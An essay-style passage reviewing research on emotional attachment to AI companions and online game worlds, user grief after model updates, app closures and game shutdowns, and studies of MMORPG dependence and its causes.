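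Danaher's argument that robots can be friends in Aristotle's highest sense therefore doesn't work for today's companions, though it might for an AI that had interests of its own and sometimes set them aside for someone. He also argues that even if robots can't be friends of this kind, they can fill other roles that friends fill and can complement friendships between people. This fallback position is much stronger, because a companion can be useful and pleasant to talk to without caring about anyone.

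### Make-believe and dual consciousness

If AI companions don't care about their users, it may seem that users who feel close to them must be either deluded or pretending. Hornsby defends a version of this view in a philosophy thesis, arguing that people who believe, in a certain way, that they are friends with a robot are delusional, while people who only imagine it are playing a game of friendship. Hornsby calls what either group has with the robot a "quasi-friendship".

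Make-believe can produce strong feelings. The philosopher Kendall Walton's standard example is a man at a horror film whose heart pounds as green slime oozes towards the camera, but who never thinks of leaving his seat. CyFishy's romance fits this well, since she knew who was writing the love letters. Some of Banks's players fit it too, because they treat an avatar as a separate being while knowing that they control it.

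In a virtual world, though, people can pretend and be friends at the same time. Two residents who play mother and daughter are pretending to be related, but they really do spend their evenings together. Boellstorff also points out that a virtual world doesn't need role play, so a friendship isn't make-believe just because it happens in one. In Joan's case, only one side was pretending, because her friends believed she was a real disabled neuropsychologist. The friend of the borrowed avatar wasn't pretending either, but was mistaken for a day about who was typing. The user of an AI companion differs from all of them, because if anyone is pretending, it may be only the user.

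Many users don't fit either of Hornsby's descriptions very well. The people Garofalo and Vecchione interviewed often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real and couldn't think or feel, but they also said their own feelings towards it were genuine. Borges, who had built Liv himself, kept telling himself it was a tool, but added, "She doesn't feel like one." He wasn't deluded, and if anything he was trying not to imagine that Liv was a person.

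In 2025, the relationship psychologists Smith, Bradbury and Karney used the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot cannot care about you and feeling connected to it anyway. It resembles an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. A person may go on feeling the connection even when they would prefer not to, unlike someone playing a game, who can normally stop when they want to.

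This seems to describe Borges better than make-believe does, but the evidence is thin. Borges was studying himself. Garofalo and Vecchione's interviewees may have opened with a disclaimer partly out of embarrassment, and a person can say that a chatbot doesn't care while half believing that it does. Some users probably are playing, some believe that the AI loves them, and the same person may move between these states within an evening.

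People's feelings can also contradict what they know when the persona belongs to a human being. After the exposure, Cloutier knew that Joan had never existed. Yet when she was talking online with Alex, who mentioned going for a walk, she replied that it would be a lovely day for Joan to go for one. Van Gelder reports that she was instantly sorry.

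## Grief when a virtual world closes or a companion changes

Joan's friends lost her when they found out who had been typing, but most people who lose an online persona lose it because a company closes a world or changes some software. These losses are a useful test of attachment because separation distress, one of its four markers, rarely shows while the other party is always available. Someone who was attached to a chatbot should grieve and find a substitute unsatisfying, while someone who only found it convenient should complain and switch to another. The test can show that some people were attached but seldom how many, because people who grieve tend to write about it and people who don't mind the loss mostly don't.

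### Players who lost a world

After 18 years, World of Warcraft closed in mainland China at midnight on 23 January 2023, during the Chinese New Year holiday. Blizzard and its Chinese distributor, NetEase, had failed to renew their licensing agreement, and players had known about the closure since November. *Last Logout* (The World of Chinese, 2023) describes how players gathered at the main gate of their capital city and typed farewells while automatic messages counted down the seconds. One said goodbye to "my youth", and another to "all you familiar strangers".

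Xu and de Wildt (2024), in *Grieving World of Warcraft's Chinese Server Shutdown*, studied what players did next. They joined players who had moved to the game's Taiwanese servers, watched those who stayed behind mourn in WeChat groups, on forums and on the video site Bilibili, and did some interviews. Players grieved for the world, their virtual bodies, the work they had put in, their friends and social networks, and the memories they had made there. Friends were probably the easiest of these to keep, because they could swap phone numbers, but it was harder to stay in touch with the familiar strangers, whose numbers players rarely had.

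Offline communities can be destroyed too. A reservoir can flood a village, and when a mine closes, the community around it may scatter within a few years. Xu and de Wildt therefore go a little too far when they conclude that online attachment differs from offline attachment because a company can instantly erase an online world and everyone in it. This erasure was also temporary. Blizzard and NetEase signed a new agreement in 2024, and the game reopened in China that summer with the old characters intact. A returning player could recover a home, a body and years of work in one evening. Their friends might choose not to return, since they'd had about a year and a half to find other things to do.

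Big Fish Games told players a month ahead that it would close Faunasphere, a small online game, less than two years old, about looking after virtual animals. Consalvo and Begy (2012) report in *What Happens at the End of the World* that the players, known as Caretakers, set up forums and a Facebook group before the closure. When a network error appeared on their screens on the afternoon of 15 March 2011, they went there to grieve, swap memories and decide what to do next. After another game, Uru, closed in 2004, hundreds of its players moved together to There and Second Life and rebuilt parts of the lost world.

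The Caretakers could move to Facebook together, but without their animals. *Players and Their Pets*, Consalvo and Begy's later book about Faunasphere, has a chapter called "Why Am I So Heartbroken?" about players' bonds with their animals. No other person controlled those animals, so losing one was more like losing an AI companion than like losing a guildmate. The other Caretakers couldn't replace a lost animal, but they understood what it had meant to its player.

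### Soulmate's last week

Users of the AI companion app Soulmate had much less notice. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that they learned at the end of September 2023 that they had a week left. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Banks asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the app closed. Most described the shutdown as a death, some literally and others metaphorically. Many discussed what to do with the companion, and most coped by saving its persona to recreate it on another platform.

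Trying to recreate a lost companion made more sense for Soulmate's users than it would for a widow, because part of what they were losing was text, which they could copy. Their efforts are also good evidence of attachment, since people who only wanted company could have downloaded another app and started afresh. But we can't infer how the typical user felt from 58 volunteers. According to the Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works, a few of them were disappointed while others were distraught.

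Banks worries that people may grieve deeply without support if nobody around them accepts that they have lost anything. The grief researcher Kenneth Doka calls this disenfranchised grief. Soulmate's users gave one another some of that support in forums, much as the Caretakers did.

### Two updates and a survey

A companion can also change while its app stays open. *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (De Freitas et al., 2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, compares two such changes. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers elsewhere, and some took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a change it had advertised beforehand. Users found GPT-5 colder and less flattering.

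The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

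The reaction was stronger for Replika, which fits its marketing for intimate relationships. But Replika's update, unlike the other, also came without warning and took away something subscribers had paid for. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The figures also count posts rather than people, and an unpopular update prompts people who rarely post to do so. De Freitas notes that words like "depressed" are not a clinical assessment, and that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most. He still expects average users to react, but more mildly.

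In the team's survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite game character or any other technology, which helps to rule out mere annoyance. But the survey included only active Replika users, which favours Replika. Players of LovePlus might have expected to mourn Nene Anegasaki, one of the game's schoolgirl characters, the most. People also tend to overestimate how badly a future loss will affect them. The paper adds controlled experiments, and De Freitas concludes from all this evidence that users feel separation distress when an update disrupts what they see as the AI's identity.

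### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers soon after the August 2025 switch because so many people had protested. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had earlier asked for more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas to newer models, and had preferred GPT-4o's style. More than 23,000 people signed a petition to keep the model (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy*, 2026), but OpenAI removed it as planned.

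OpenAI's main argument was that few people still used GPT-4o, with only 0.1% of users choosing it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Only paying subscribers could choose the model, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates how many people preferred it. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% of them is still hundreds of thousands of people.

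Not everyone who wanted GPT-4o back was grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments on the first switch away from the model. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a model that felt like a friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new one contradicted itself and struggled with reasoning. Both wanted the old model back, so their signatures on a petition would have looked the same. OpenAI couldn't easily have told them apart by what they first used ChatGPT for, either. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of the top posts in a Reddit community, found that members had mostly drifted into relationships while using a chatbot for something else. Some had since bought wedding rings, and grief over model updates was among the community's main concerns.

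Users who wanted GPT-4o back often called its successors "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint by comparing several generations of GPT models and found that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, users probably missed GPT-4o's particular manner rather than kindness in general, as attachment theory would predict. The test may also have failed to detect a kind of warmth that users could feel.

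### Andrea and Xander

Hollis (2026), in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, followed one person, whom she calls Andrea, by email and direct message from May to October 2025. Andrea is a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who described her Replika companion, Xander, as her first real friendship "in decades". She prefers writing to speaking, and Xander never objected to how she communicated. It kept her company through burnout and sensory meltdowns. She could also imagine being touched without the sensory overload that real touch causes her.

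Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status, and a later reset left only the name. Andrea tried to repair the companion with old conversation logs and with prompts that other Replika users had shared. She also tried ChatGPT, Gemini and another companion app, Nomi, but couldn't connect in the same way with any of them. She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for two subscriptions while trying to get the money back. She tried not to cry in front of her husband. Even her therapist, who specialised in grief, recognised the loss only some of the time.

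Hollis calls this an ambiguous loss, the family therapist Pauline Boss's term for a loss that nobody can confirm. The usual examples are a missing relative and a relative with dementia. The term fits Andrea's loss of Xander well, because something named Xander still answered her messages.

Hollis studied only Andrea and had to rely on her own account, so the study can't show how common such grief is, but it raises a problem that larger studies miss. Andrea seems to have benefited a lot from Xander before the update and very little afterwards, yet she couldn't give it up. The company's update may therefore have made her attachment unhealthy. A clinician who met her only in the autumn might well have blamed her for choosing a chatbot in the first place.

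### A summer of closures in China

On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules on humanlike AI came into force, and several of the country's largest technology companies closed their companion services. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut its service down immediately. ByteDance's Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye to him and cried for days.

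冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI Lover, Gone This Summer") tells the story of Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. She knew the date her AI companion, Ai Rui, would disappear but was too busy to think about it. That evening she asked it what they should eat, and it replied that it wanted her beef stew. She wrote back that it should wait for her to come home, but got a system notice that the agent no longer existed and her message could not be sent. She had never told anyone about the relationship. Afterwards she read their old conversations at night until she fell asleep.

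A proper farewell may not help much by itself. Another woman surnamed Li, a postgraduate from Kunming, had talked with a character based on the video game figure Scaramouche, sometimes for five hours a day or more. She had time to prepare, and she saved screenshots every day. They spent their last day going over shared memories of watching fireworks and cooking, and she told the character that she would find him again. She then built similar agents on other platforms, but all of them disappointed her.

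Another user, surnamed Chen, had modelled an agent on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it since the previous November. She told Sixth Tone that it had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. But the closure did not end her longing for the agent, at least at first. She joined a protest group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her ex elsewhere, and she would happily pay to have the Doubao version back.

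Some users told 冷杉RECORD that they had no emotional dependence on their agents and were only defending their digital intellectual property. Their country's rules are meant to prevent emotional dependence, so admitting to grief could look like an argument for the ban. Researchers who count expressions of sadness in public posts would probably miss these users.

### Whether it is still the same companion

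Cheng Yu could have tried to move Ai Rui elsewhere, but chose not to because, like some other users, she thought the result wouldn't be him. Users can copy a companion's description and old conversations, but not the model that shaped its manner. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) ("When an AI Companion Company Dies") points out that safety rules also shape what a character says, and that a chat log preserves its past replies but not how it would have replied in later conversations.

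LambdaMOO's residents recognised Mr. Bungle under his new name, Dr. Jest, because he behaved the same way. After an update, by contrast, an AI companion may keep its name but behave in a way its user doesn't recognise.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people make sense of losing an AI companion. They collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about AI relationships, used a language model to pick out those that might be about an ending, and closely read about 800. (Their count of over 80,000 posts about endings is probably too high. When the two lead researchers read 500 random posts themselves, only a tenth were about endings, which would make about 31,000.) Many users thought of the companion as separate from the model and the company. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Others blamed the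 company for trapping or possessing a companion they believed was still there underneath.

A minority of users thought the model and the companion were the same. One had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o and realised that the GPT-5 versions would have all the memories but would not be the ones who had shared them. Another user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, said of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

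Both groups could be right about their own companions. If Rui had a short description and most of his manner came from GPT-4o, moving him to another model would leave little that his user could recognise. A character with a long, detailed description and a lot of saved dialogue might stay more recognisable. The model may also change during a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post explaining that ChatGPT may switch to another model when the subject becomes sensitive or emotional. Someone who is upset may therefore notice the change when they most want comfort.

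Researchers could test how much of the change users perceive by having them talk to their own companion, with the same description and memories, on either the old model or the new one, without saying which. If users couldn't tell the two apart, their grief would come mainly from knowing that something had changed. That grief would still be understandable, because most of us would be upset to learn that an identical twin had replaced a friend. But the company should then work on how it announces updates before it tries to imitate the old model.

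### Who is left afterwards

When a game closes, its players lose the place, but the players themselves don't change. They can stay in touch or start again in another game, and reminisce about a boss they beat together. The user of an AI companion may lose the only other party to the relationship, or find it altered under the same name, and then nobody else remembers what the two of them did together.

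Players also lose each other. Nardi's guild leader Loro once vanished without a word, which must have felt much like a companion's disappearance. But Loro later turned up in another guild and got Nardi invited. Li's search for Scaramouche, by contrast, is one-sided.

Everyone at the city gate in Azeroth was losing the same world. Soulmate's users held digital funerals, but each had lost a different companion, which the other mourners had never met. The others could sympathise with that kind of loss but couldn't say what was special about the particular companion. A user needs friends who knew the companion for that, as Borges's friends knew Liv, and someone like Cheng Yu, who has kept the relationship secret, has no such friends.

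No study has compared players and companion users using the same questions, so this evidence doesn't prove that losing a companion hurts more than losing a world. A player who spent 18 years in World of Warcraft may well have lost more than someone who had chatted with an app for a few months. The comparison does suggest that players usually have better help available, because the people they would turn to are often the people they played with.

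### What a good ending requires

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) identifies two traits that make endings difficult. A companion relationship has no natural endpoint, unlike a friendship that fades when someone moves away, and the company can end it by withdrawing the product.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could undo the change often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded old letters and conversations into the chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Those who thought the change was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find its end easier to accept. One set firm rules against sending one last message or looking for a replacement character. Another, whose companion had helped them realise that they were transgender, left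 to live more fully offline.

People who decide to leave are presumably more ready to leave, and people who think a companion can't be fixed have no reason to post a request for help, so we can't conclude that control or finality makes the grief easier. The paper also opens with a counterexample, a married father who uninstalled a roleplay app because it was taking up too much of his time and then wrote that he felt empty and broken.

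From these findings and research on grief, the three researchers developed mock-ups of an app that prepares users for an ending. The companion is a cloud, which people expect to drift apart eventually. If the user has done something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider finishing. The cloud may also suggest this, explaining that what the user has practised will "leave with you, not with me". Users then hold a farewell together, which acknowledges that the companion mattered but was not real. Later screens list what the user has managed with other people and help them write to a friend. Roleplay is labelled and has a visible exit button.

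The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these designs yet. Their most convincing idea is that a company should say clearly what has changed and whether it is permanent, since uncertainty about this kept people stuck trying to repair what had changed. Having the cloud propose the ending is riskier. Some users in the researchers' data were distressed because they thought their AI had broken up with them, and someone who hasn't asked to leave could take the cloud's kind speech the same way. The designs also assume that users have other people to turn to. The researchers admit that some don't, and Andrea cried alone even though she had a husband and a therapist.

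Hollis suggests more practical measures, including about 30 days' notice of major changes, the option to stay on an older version, records that users can take with them, and directions to grief support. These partly conflict with the cloud, which is meant to help people let go of a companion, because an older version and a full set of exported records help them hold on to it. Exported records can also do harm, as they did for the user who kept reviving a companion from an archive.

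The better approach should depend on whether the company can preserve the persona. If the old model will keep running, letting people stay on it avoids the loss for now, though a company may have good safety reasons to retire a model. If the company is retiring the model, it would be kinder to give users their conversations as a keepsake and admit that no other app will bring the character back. A transfer that only partly works may be worse. Tang, a Doubao user who had developed stories with her characters, moved them to Maoxiang and soon gave up because of the advertisements and because the characters kept slipping out of role.

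There is little evidence on how much advance notice helps users, though giving it seems obviously kind. Faunasphere's players had a month, GPT-4o's users had 15 days the second time, and Replika's had none, but these cases differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. A company already planning to retire a model could test this by randomly giving users either two weeks or two months with both the old and new versions, then asking all of them how they are six months later.

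A bankrupt company may have no money for any of this. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Knapp (2026) reported the filing the next day in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*. Users could export their data if the service closed, but 爱范儿 noted that the company had not promised to move their characters anywhere.

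Character.AI may not close. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models, at just over $32 million, and said that the service would continue. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a Delaware court was to decide on 7 and 8 December whether the sale could go through. If the sale goes through, about 12 million monthly users will keep their characters for now, but the new owner will be free to replace the models those characters run on.

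## Dependence on online games

When World of Warcraft closed in mainland China, many players wanted it back. Other players want to play less but can't, even though they are free to log off. Researchers have studied these players for about two decades and still disagree about whether they are ill, unhappy or just very enthusiastic. Dependence on an MMORPG is also hard to distinguish from attachment, because logging off usually means leaving friends too.

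### What players mean by "addicted"

For *The Demographics, Motivations, and Derived Experiences of Users*, Yee (2006) surveyed 30,000 MMORPG players over three years and found that they played for an average of 22 hours a week. About half the players in Yee's surveys considered themselves addicted. Maressa Orzack, a clinical psychologist at Harvard, told the press that 40% of World of Warcraft players were addicted. But according to Iowa State University's *Playing video games to cope with anxiety may increase risk for addiction* (2018), research by the psychologist Douglas Gentile put the rate of gaming disorder among gamers at 2% to 8%. These figures evidently reflect different meanings of addiction.

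Nardi found that World of Warcraft players often used the word "addiction" as a compliment. Calling yourself an addict meant that you loved the game and belonged with others who did. One man who had got a friend to start playing joked that he was like a crack pusher. Players also used the word seriously, about people whose play had crowded out the rest of their lives. A Chinese player told Nardi that you are addicted when you have given up everything else for the game, which is close to how psychologists define dependence.

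Nardi borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that an absorbing activity goes wrong when it grows out of proportion to the rest of life. Six hours of play may therefore be fine during the holidays but harmful the night before an exam. What the person would otherwise be doing also matters. One of Nardi's guildmates, who had several convictions for car theft, said that playing kept him from going back to prison. A boy called Bryce, who was bored by high school, threw tantrums when his parents tried to separate him from the game. At college he discovered that he loved biology, and he easily cut down on playing.

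Boellstorff discusses addiction at the end of his chapter on intimacy in *Coming of Age in Second Life*, after friendship, sexuality, love and family. Because Second Life has no levels or treasure, love is a better comparison for heavy use than gambling or drug use, the comparisons most researchers make for heavy gaming. A resident who can't stay logged off may be unable to stay away from particular people. This can still do harm, since people neglect their children for love affairs too. But limiting such a resident's hours would also take away their friends, unlike limiting a gambler's time on a slot machine.

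### The diagnosis and its critics

The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, released in 2018 and in effect since 2022. People with the disorder have trouble controlling their gaming, give it priority over other interests and daily activities, and keep playing, or play even more, despite the harm it does. For a diagnosis, this must seriously impair their family life, social life, education or work, normally for at least a year. The criteria do not include a minimum number of hours played.

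The American Psychiatric Association had been more hesitant. In 2013 it listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition that needed more study, and proposed that a diagnosis should require at least five of nine symptoms. These include being preoccupied with games and playing to relieve a bad mood, both of which are true of many contented players.

In 2016, more than twenty scholars, with the game researcher Espen Aarseth as first author, published an open paper against the WHO's plan. They argued that the research was poor and relied too heavily on criteria for drug use and gambling, and that experts didn't agree on the symptoms. They also feared that a diagnosis would feed a moral panic and stigmatise healthy players. The psychologist Joël Billieux, who has since questioned whether anyone is addicted to ChatGPT, defends the gaming diagnosis. He and his colleagues think it is useful for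 people who need treatment, and that clinicians can tell high involvement from illness.

There is some evidence that addiction to a game can be distinguished from enthusiasm for it. John Charlton and Ian Danforth surveyed 442 players of the MMORPG Asheron's Call and reported in 2007 that thinking about the game a lot, getting a buzz from it and wanting to play more were signs of both. The signs more specific to addiction were conflict with other parts of life, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down and letting the game dominate one's behaviour. The WHO's definition relies mostly on these more specific signs, whereas the American list also includes signs of enthusiasm.

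Recent studies also suggest that the WHO was right not to count hours played. Older research relied on players' estimates of their own hours, which are unreliable. Matti Vuorre and colleagues (2022) instead obtained records from the publishers of seven games, including the MMORPG Eve Online, and surveyed nearly 39,000 players up to three times over six weeks. They found little or no evidence that playing more made people feel better or worse. Nick Ballou and colleagues (2025) compared over 140,000 hours of recorded Nintendo play with the well-being of 703 American adults. Hours played didn't predict well-being, but players who felt that gaming fitted well into their lives reported higher well-being.

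These are averages, mostly for people who have no problem with games. If playing harmed 3% of players and did the rest a little good, the average could easily be near zero. So the studies count against treating long hours as a symptom, but they don't rule out gaming disorder. The critics' better point is that the diagnosis doesn't identify causes. Bryce, for example, might have met the criteria at sixteen, but he turned out to need a subject he liked.

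### Displacement or compensation

One explanation of dependence begins with the game:

1. Someone starts playing a game that is enjoyable and rewards long sessions.
2. The hours come out of sleep, work and time with other people.
3. Their grades, health and friendships get worse.
4. The game is now one of the few good things left, so they play even more.

This is displacement. The rival explanation, compensation, begins with the player:

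1. Someone is lonely, under stress or failing at something.
2. The game offers company, success or a break from worrying.
3. This works, so they play more.
4. The original problem continues, and may get worse because they are avoiding it.

Either way, the result is an unhappy person who plays too much, so researchers can't tell the two explanations apart with a survey taken at a single moment. They have to find out which came first, the unhappiness or the heavy play. If displacement is right, people who were doing well before they started playing should get worse. If compensation is right, their problems should come before the heavy play, and solving those problems should reduce the play even though the game is still available, as happened with Bryce.

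The strongest advocate of compensation is Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, one of the scholars who opposed the WHO's plan. His *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors* (2014) surveyed 702 World of Warcraft players from a fan forum, who were about 24 years old on average and 89% male. He asked about five problems, including lost sleep, missed meals and lost friends. Stressed, lonely and socially anxious players had somewhat more of them, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.30. When he added the players' motives to the analysis, none of these three traits was still a statistically significant predictor. Playing to escape and playing to achieve both predicted problems strongly, but playing to socialise didn't. He concluded that unhappy people get into trouble with the game because of what they use it for.

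His figures support this better for stress than for loneliness. When he added motives to the analysis, the coefficient for stress fell by more than half, from 0.254 to 0.107, but the one for loneliness barely moved, from 0.092 to 0.085. Neither was then significant at his strict 1% threshold, though both would have been at the usual 5%. So lonely players may have had problems for reasons that his three motives don't cover. The survey also can't show whether the motives or the problems came first, because someone who has lost friends over a game may then start playing to forget the loss.

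*Excessive internet use*, a thesis, reports that escapist play was associated with more problems among people with high stress or low self-esteem, and was less of a problem for everyone else. This fits well with the idea that people play to compensate for difficulties in their lives. Someone whose life is going well may enjoy getting away from it for an evening without neglecting anything serious.

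Scott Caplan, Dmitri Williams and Nick Yee had surveyed players of the MMORPG EverQuest II in 2009. Kardefelt-Winther reports that they too found that problems had more to do with escapism than with other motives, and that playing to socialise wasn't a risk. Unlike him, they didn't find that achievement was a risk, but they had asked about competing with and dominating others, while he asked about advancing in the game. The amount of play is also relevant. In one of Yee's own analyses, escapism was the best predictor of problematic play (0.31), but weekly hours came a close second (0.27).

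The best evidence for displacement is an experiment published in 2007 by Joshua Smyth, a psychologist then at Syracuse University. He randomly assigned 100 students to play an arcade game, a console game, a solo computer game or an MMORPG for a month. The MMORPG group played for the most hours. They reported worse health and sleep than the others, and said that the game interfered more with their studies and offline social life. They also enjoyed themselves more, made more new friends and were keener to continue. Because the games were assigned at random, any difference in loneliness or stress between the groups at the start would have been due to chance. An MMORPG can evidently take time away from studies and offline social life even for ordinary students who weren't looking for an escape. But the study was small, lasted only a month and didn't show that the players became dependent.

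Longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly, find evidence of both compensation and displacement. Jeroen Lemmens and colleagues surveyed 543 Dutch adolescent gamers twice, six months apart. Those who were lonelier, less socially skilled or lower in self-esteem at the first survey had more problems with gaming at the second, as compensation predicts. But problem gamers also became lonelier over the six months, as displacement predicts. Gentile and colleagues followed about 3,000 children and teenagers in Singapore for two years. Those who were impulsive or socially awkward, or who already played a lot, were more likely to become problem gamers. After they did, their grades fell and they became more depressed and anxious.

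In both studies, existing troubles help to explain which gamers develop problems, and heavy play then adds to those troubles. Both studies covered gamers of all kinds, but Nardi cites a longitudinal survey of 499 online players by Seay and Kraut. The great majority never developed problems, and poor self-control came before problematic play. Problems also tend to be temporary. When Michael Scharkow and colleagues followed 902 German gamers for two years, only about 1% had serious problems throughout.

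### Absorption and stress

If people play to cope, the game ought to help them, at least for a while. Jeffrey Snodgrass, an anthropologist at Colorado State University, has studied when games do help. He has also studied spirit mediums in Rajasthan, and in an interview with Wu (2026), *Jeffrey G. Snodgrass on his book, The Avatar Faculty*, he compares the mediums' "sacred role-play" with secular role-play in games. Both can involve absorption, in which people stop noticing their surroundings and feel that they have become someone else.

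For *Magical Flight and Monstrous Stress* (2011), Snodgrass and his colleagues observed World of Warcraft players in the game, interviewed some and surveyed others. The survey used questions they had written to measure absorption in the game. Colorado State University (2011) reports that players who became more absorbed also reported more relief from stress. Some compared the experience to meditation, and others to a great game of chess in which you are one of the pieces. But some players enjoyed losing themselves so much that they couldn't control their play, and they ended up more stressed than before. Snodgrass concluded that escape is good for people if it is controlled and temporary.

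That is sensible, but partly true by definition, because being unable to control the escape is already one of the main signs of dependence. It would be more useful to predict which players will lose control. In *Restorative Magical Adventure or Warcrack?* (2012), Snodgrass's team used interviews and a survey to look for an answer in players' motives, drawing on three broad ones that Yee had identified: achievement, social contact and immersion in the game's world. The team's later work cites this study among those linking achievement-oriented raiding to distress. A raider trying to beat a difficult monster can't easily treat the evening as a rest, especially when other people depend on the result.

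Alessandro Giardina and colleagues distinguished different kinds of escape in *From active escapism to virtual withdrawal* (2024). Players had more problems if they used games to escape from failure, became very absorbed, or withdrew into the virtual world. What the researchers call active escapism didn't predict problems. Absorption therefore seems to be a risk as well as a pleasure, roughly as Snodgrass had found in World of Warcraft.

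A player's bond with their avatar is a poor warning sign. In *Player-avatar bonds and gaming benefits and risks*, Snodgrass, Sagstetter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 149 North American gamers about bonds similar to those Banks had described. Players who used the avatar as a substitute self reported both more benefits and more risks, but so did players with other kinds of bond. A survey this small could have missed real differences between types of bond, but it gives no reason to worry more about someone who treats an avatar as a friend than about someone who treats it as a better version of themselves.

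### Why it is hard to log off

People keep playing partly because of how the game is designed. In World of Warcraft, a new character reaches the second level within minutes, and later levels take longer and longer. By the time progress slows, the player has put in so much time and effort that it is hard to quit. Defeated monsters drop treasure partly at random, so any fight might be the one that drops something valuable. The game has no ending, and other players continue to advance while a player is away. Critics compare such rewards to a slot machine's, and the achievement findings suggest that they contribute to dependence, but most players face the same rewards without becoming dependent.

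The other players are harder to leave. Shawna Kelly, who studied newcomers to World of Warcraft for her doctorate, resented the demands that the game and its players made on her time. In *Running with Newbies* (2012), she describes repeatedly creating characters that nobody knew were hers, and moving to a new server several times so that she could play in peace. Second Life residents with an "escape alt" did much the same. Guilds that race to finish the hardest dungeons can be very demanding. One such guild expelled a couple, Lainey and Vern, for missing a single raid at the end of their university exams, although Lainey had attended about 99% of raids and was by her account its best healer.

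Playing to socialise, however, didn't predict problems for either Kardefelt-Winther or Caplan's team, probably because they asked whether people enjoyed chatting and making friends in the game. Marek, the imagined healer who logs in out of duty to his guild, would say no and still play every evening. In a separate survey of 626 adult MMORPG players, those with more supportive friends in the game spent more time there, and those with few supportive relationships offline tended to have more problematic use. Obligations to a guild probably do most harm to people who have nobody expecting them offline.

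### Friends and guilds that help people stop

Players do a good deal to limit their own play. Kelly's newcomers developed their own strategies for playing less, and she thinks calling them addicts would hide this. Seay and Kraut break self-control into three steps: noticing how much you play, judging whether it is too much, and rewarding or punishing yourself accordingly. Kel, a student in Nardi's guild Scarlet Raven, did all three in one post on the guild's website. He wrote that he had suspended his account because of his grades and would return in a month or so if they improved.

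Nardi adds that guildmates can encourage a player to take a break. They told Kel that they would miss him, but that school came first. When a high-school pupil with a grade average of 0.38 (out of 4) announced that his father had confiscated his computer, they told him to get his grades up. His guildmates gave him a reason to keep playing, but they were also telling him to stop. They said that he could come back, and a player who fears losing his friends may find it easier to take a break if they promise to be there afterwards.

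According to Colorado State University, Snodgrass's second 2011 study, *Enhancing One Life Rather Than Living Two*, found that it was healthier to play with people one already knew offline. These friends could help regulate a player's gaming, and players could carry good experiences from the game into the rest of their lives. Playing with friends also made it harder to become absorbed in the game, which reduced both the risk and the relaxation. A University of Hawai‘i study, Clark (2006), likewise found that playing with real-life friends and belonging to a social guild may be associated with less addiction. Offline friends may protect players, but players who have them are also less likely to be lonely in the first place, and neither study rules out that this explains the results.

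After their expulsion, Lainey and Vern founded their own guild, which Snodgrass's team calls the Knights of Good. Its motto was that real life comes first. It had a core of about 15 committed raiders and another 35 to 40 friends and relatives. The guild raided a few times a week, and members signed up in advance, but nobody had to come. It paused for class projects and changed its schedule when a member had to attend to something in Iraq. Vern, who led the raids, encouraged people who made mistakes and gave up his own place if he was playing badly.

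The researchers spent about six months with the guild in 2011 and 2012, watching its raids and interviewing 21 members, including all the core raiders, one of whom was a co-author. Many members described themselves as "recovering" hardcore raiders and said the guild helped them keep their hours reasonable, although they still felt the pull to play harder. The Knights of Good relied on example and on members not wanting to let Lainey and Vern down, whereas China has since limited minors' playing time by law.

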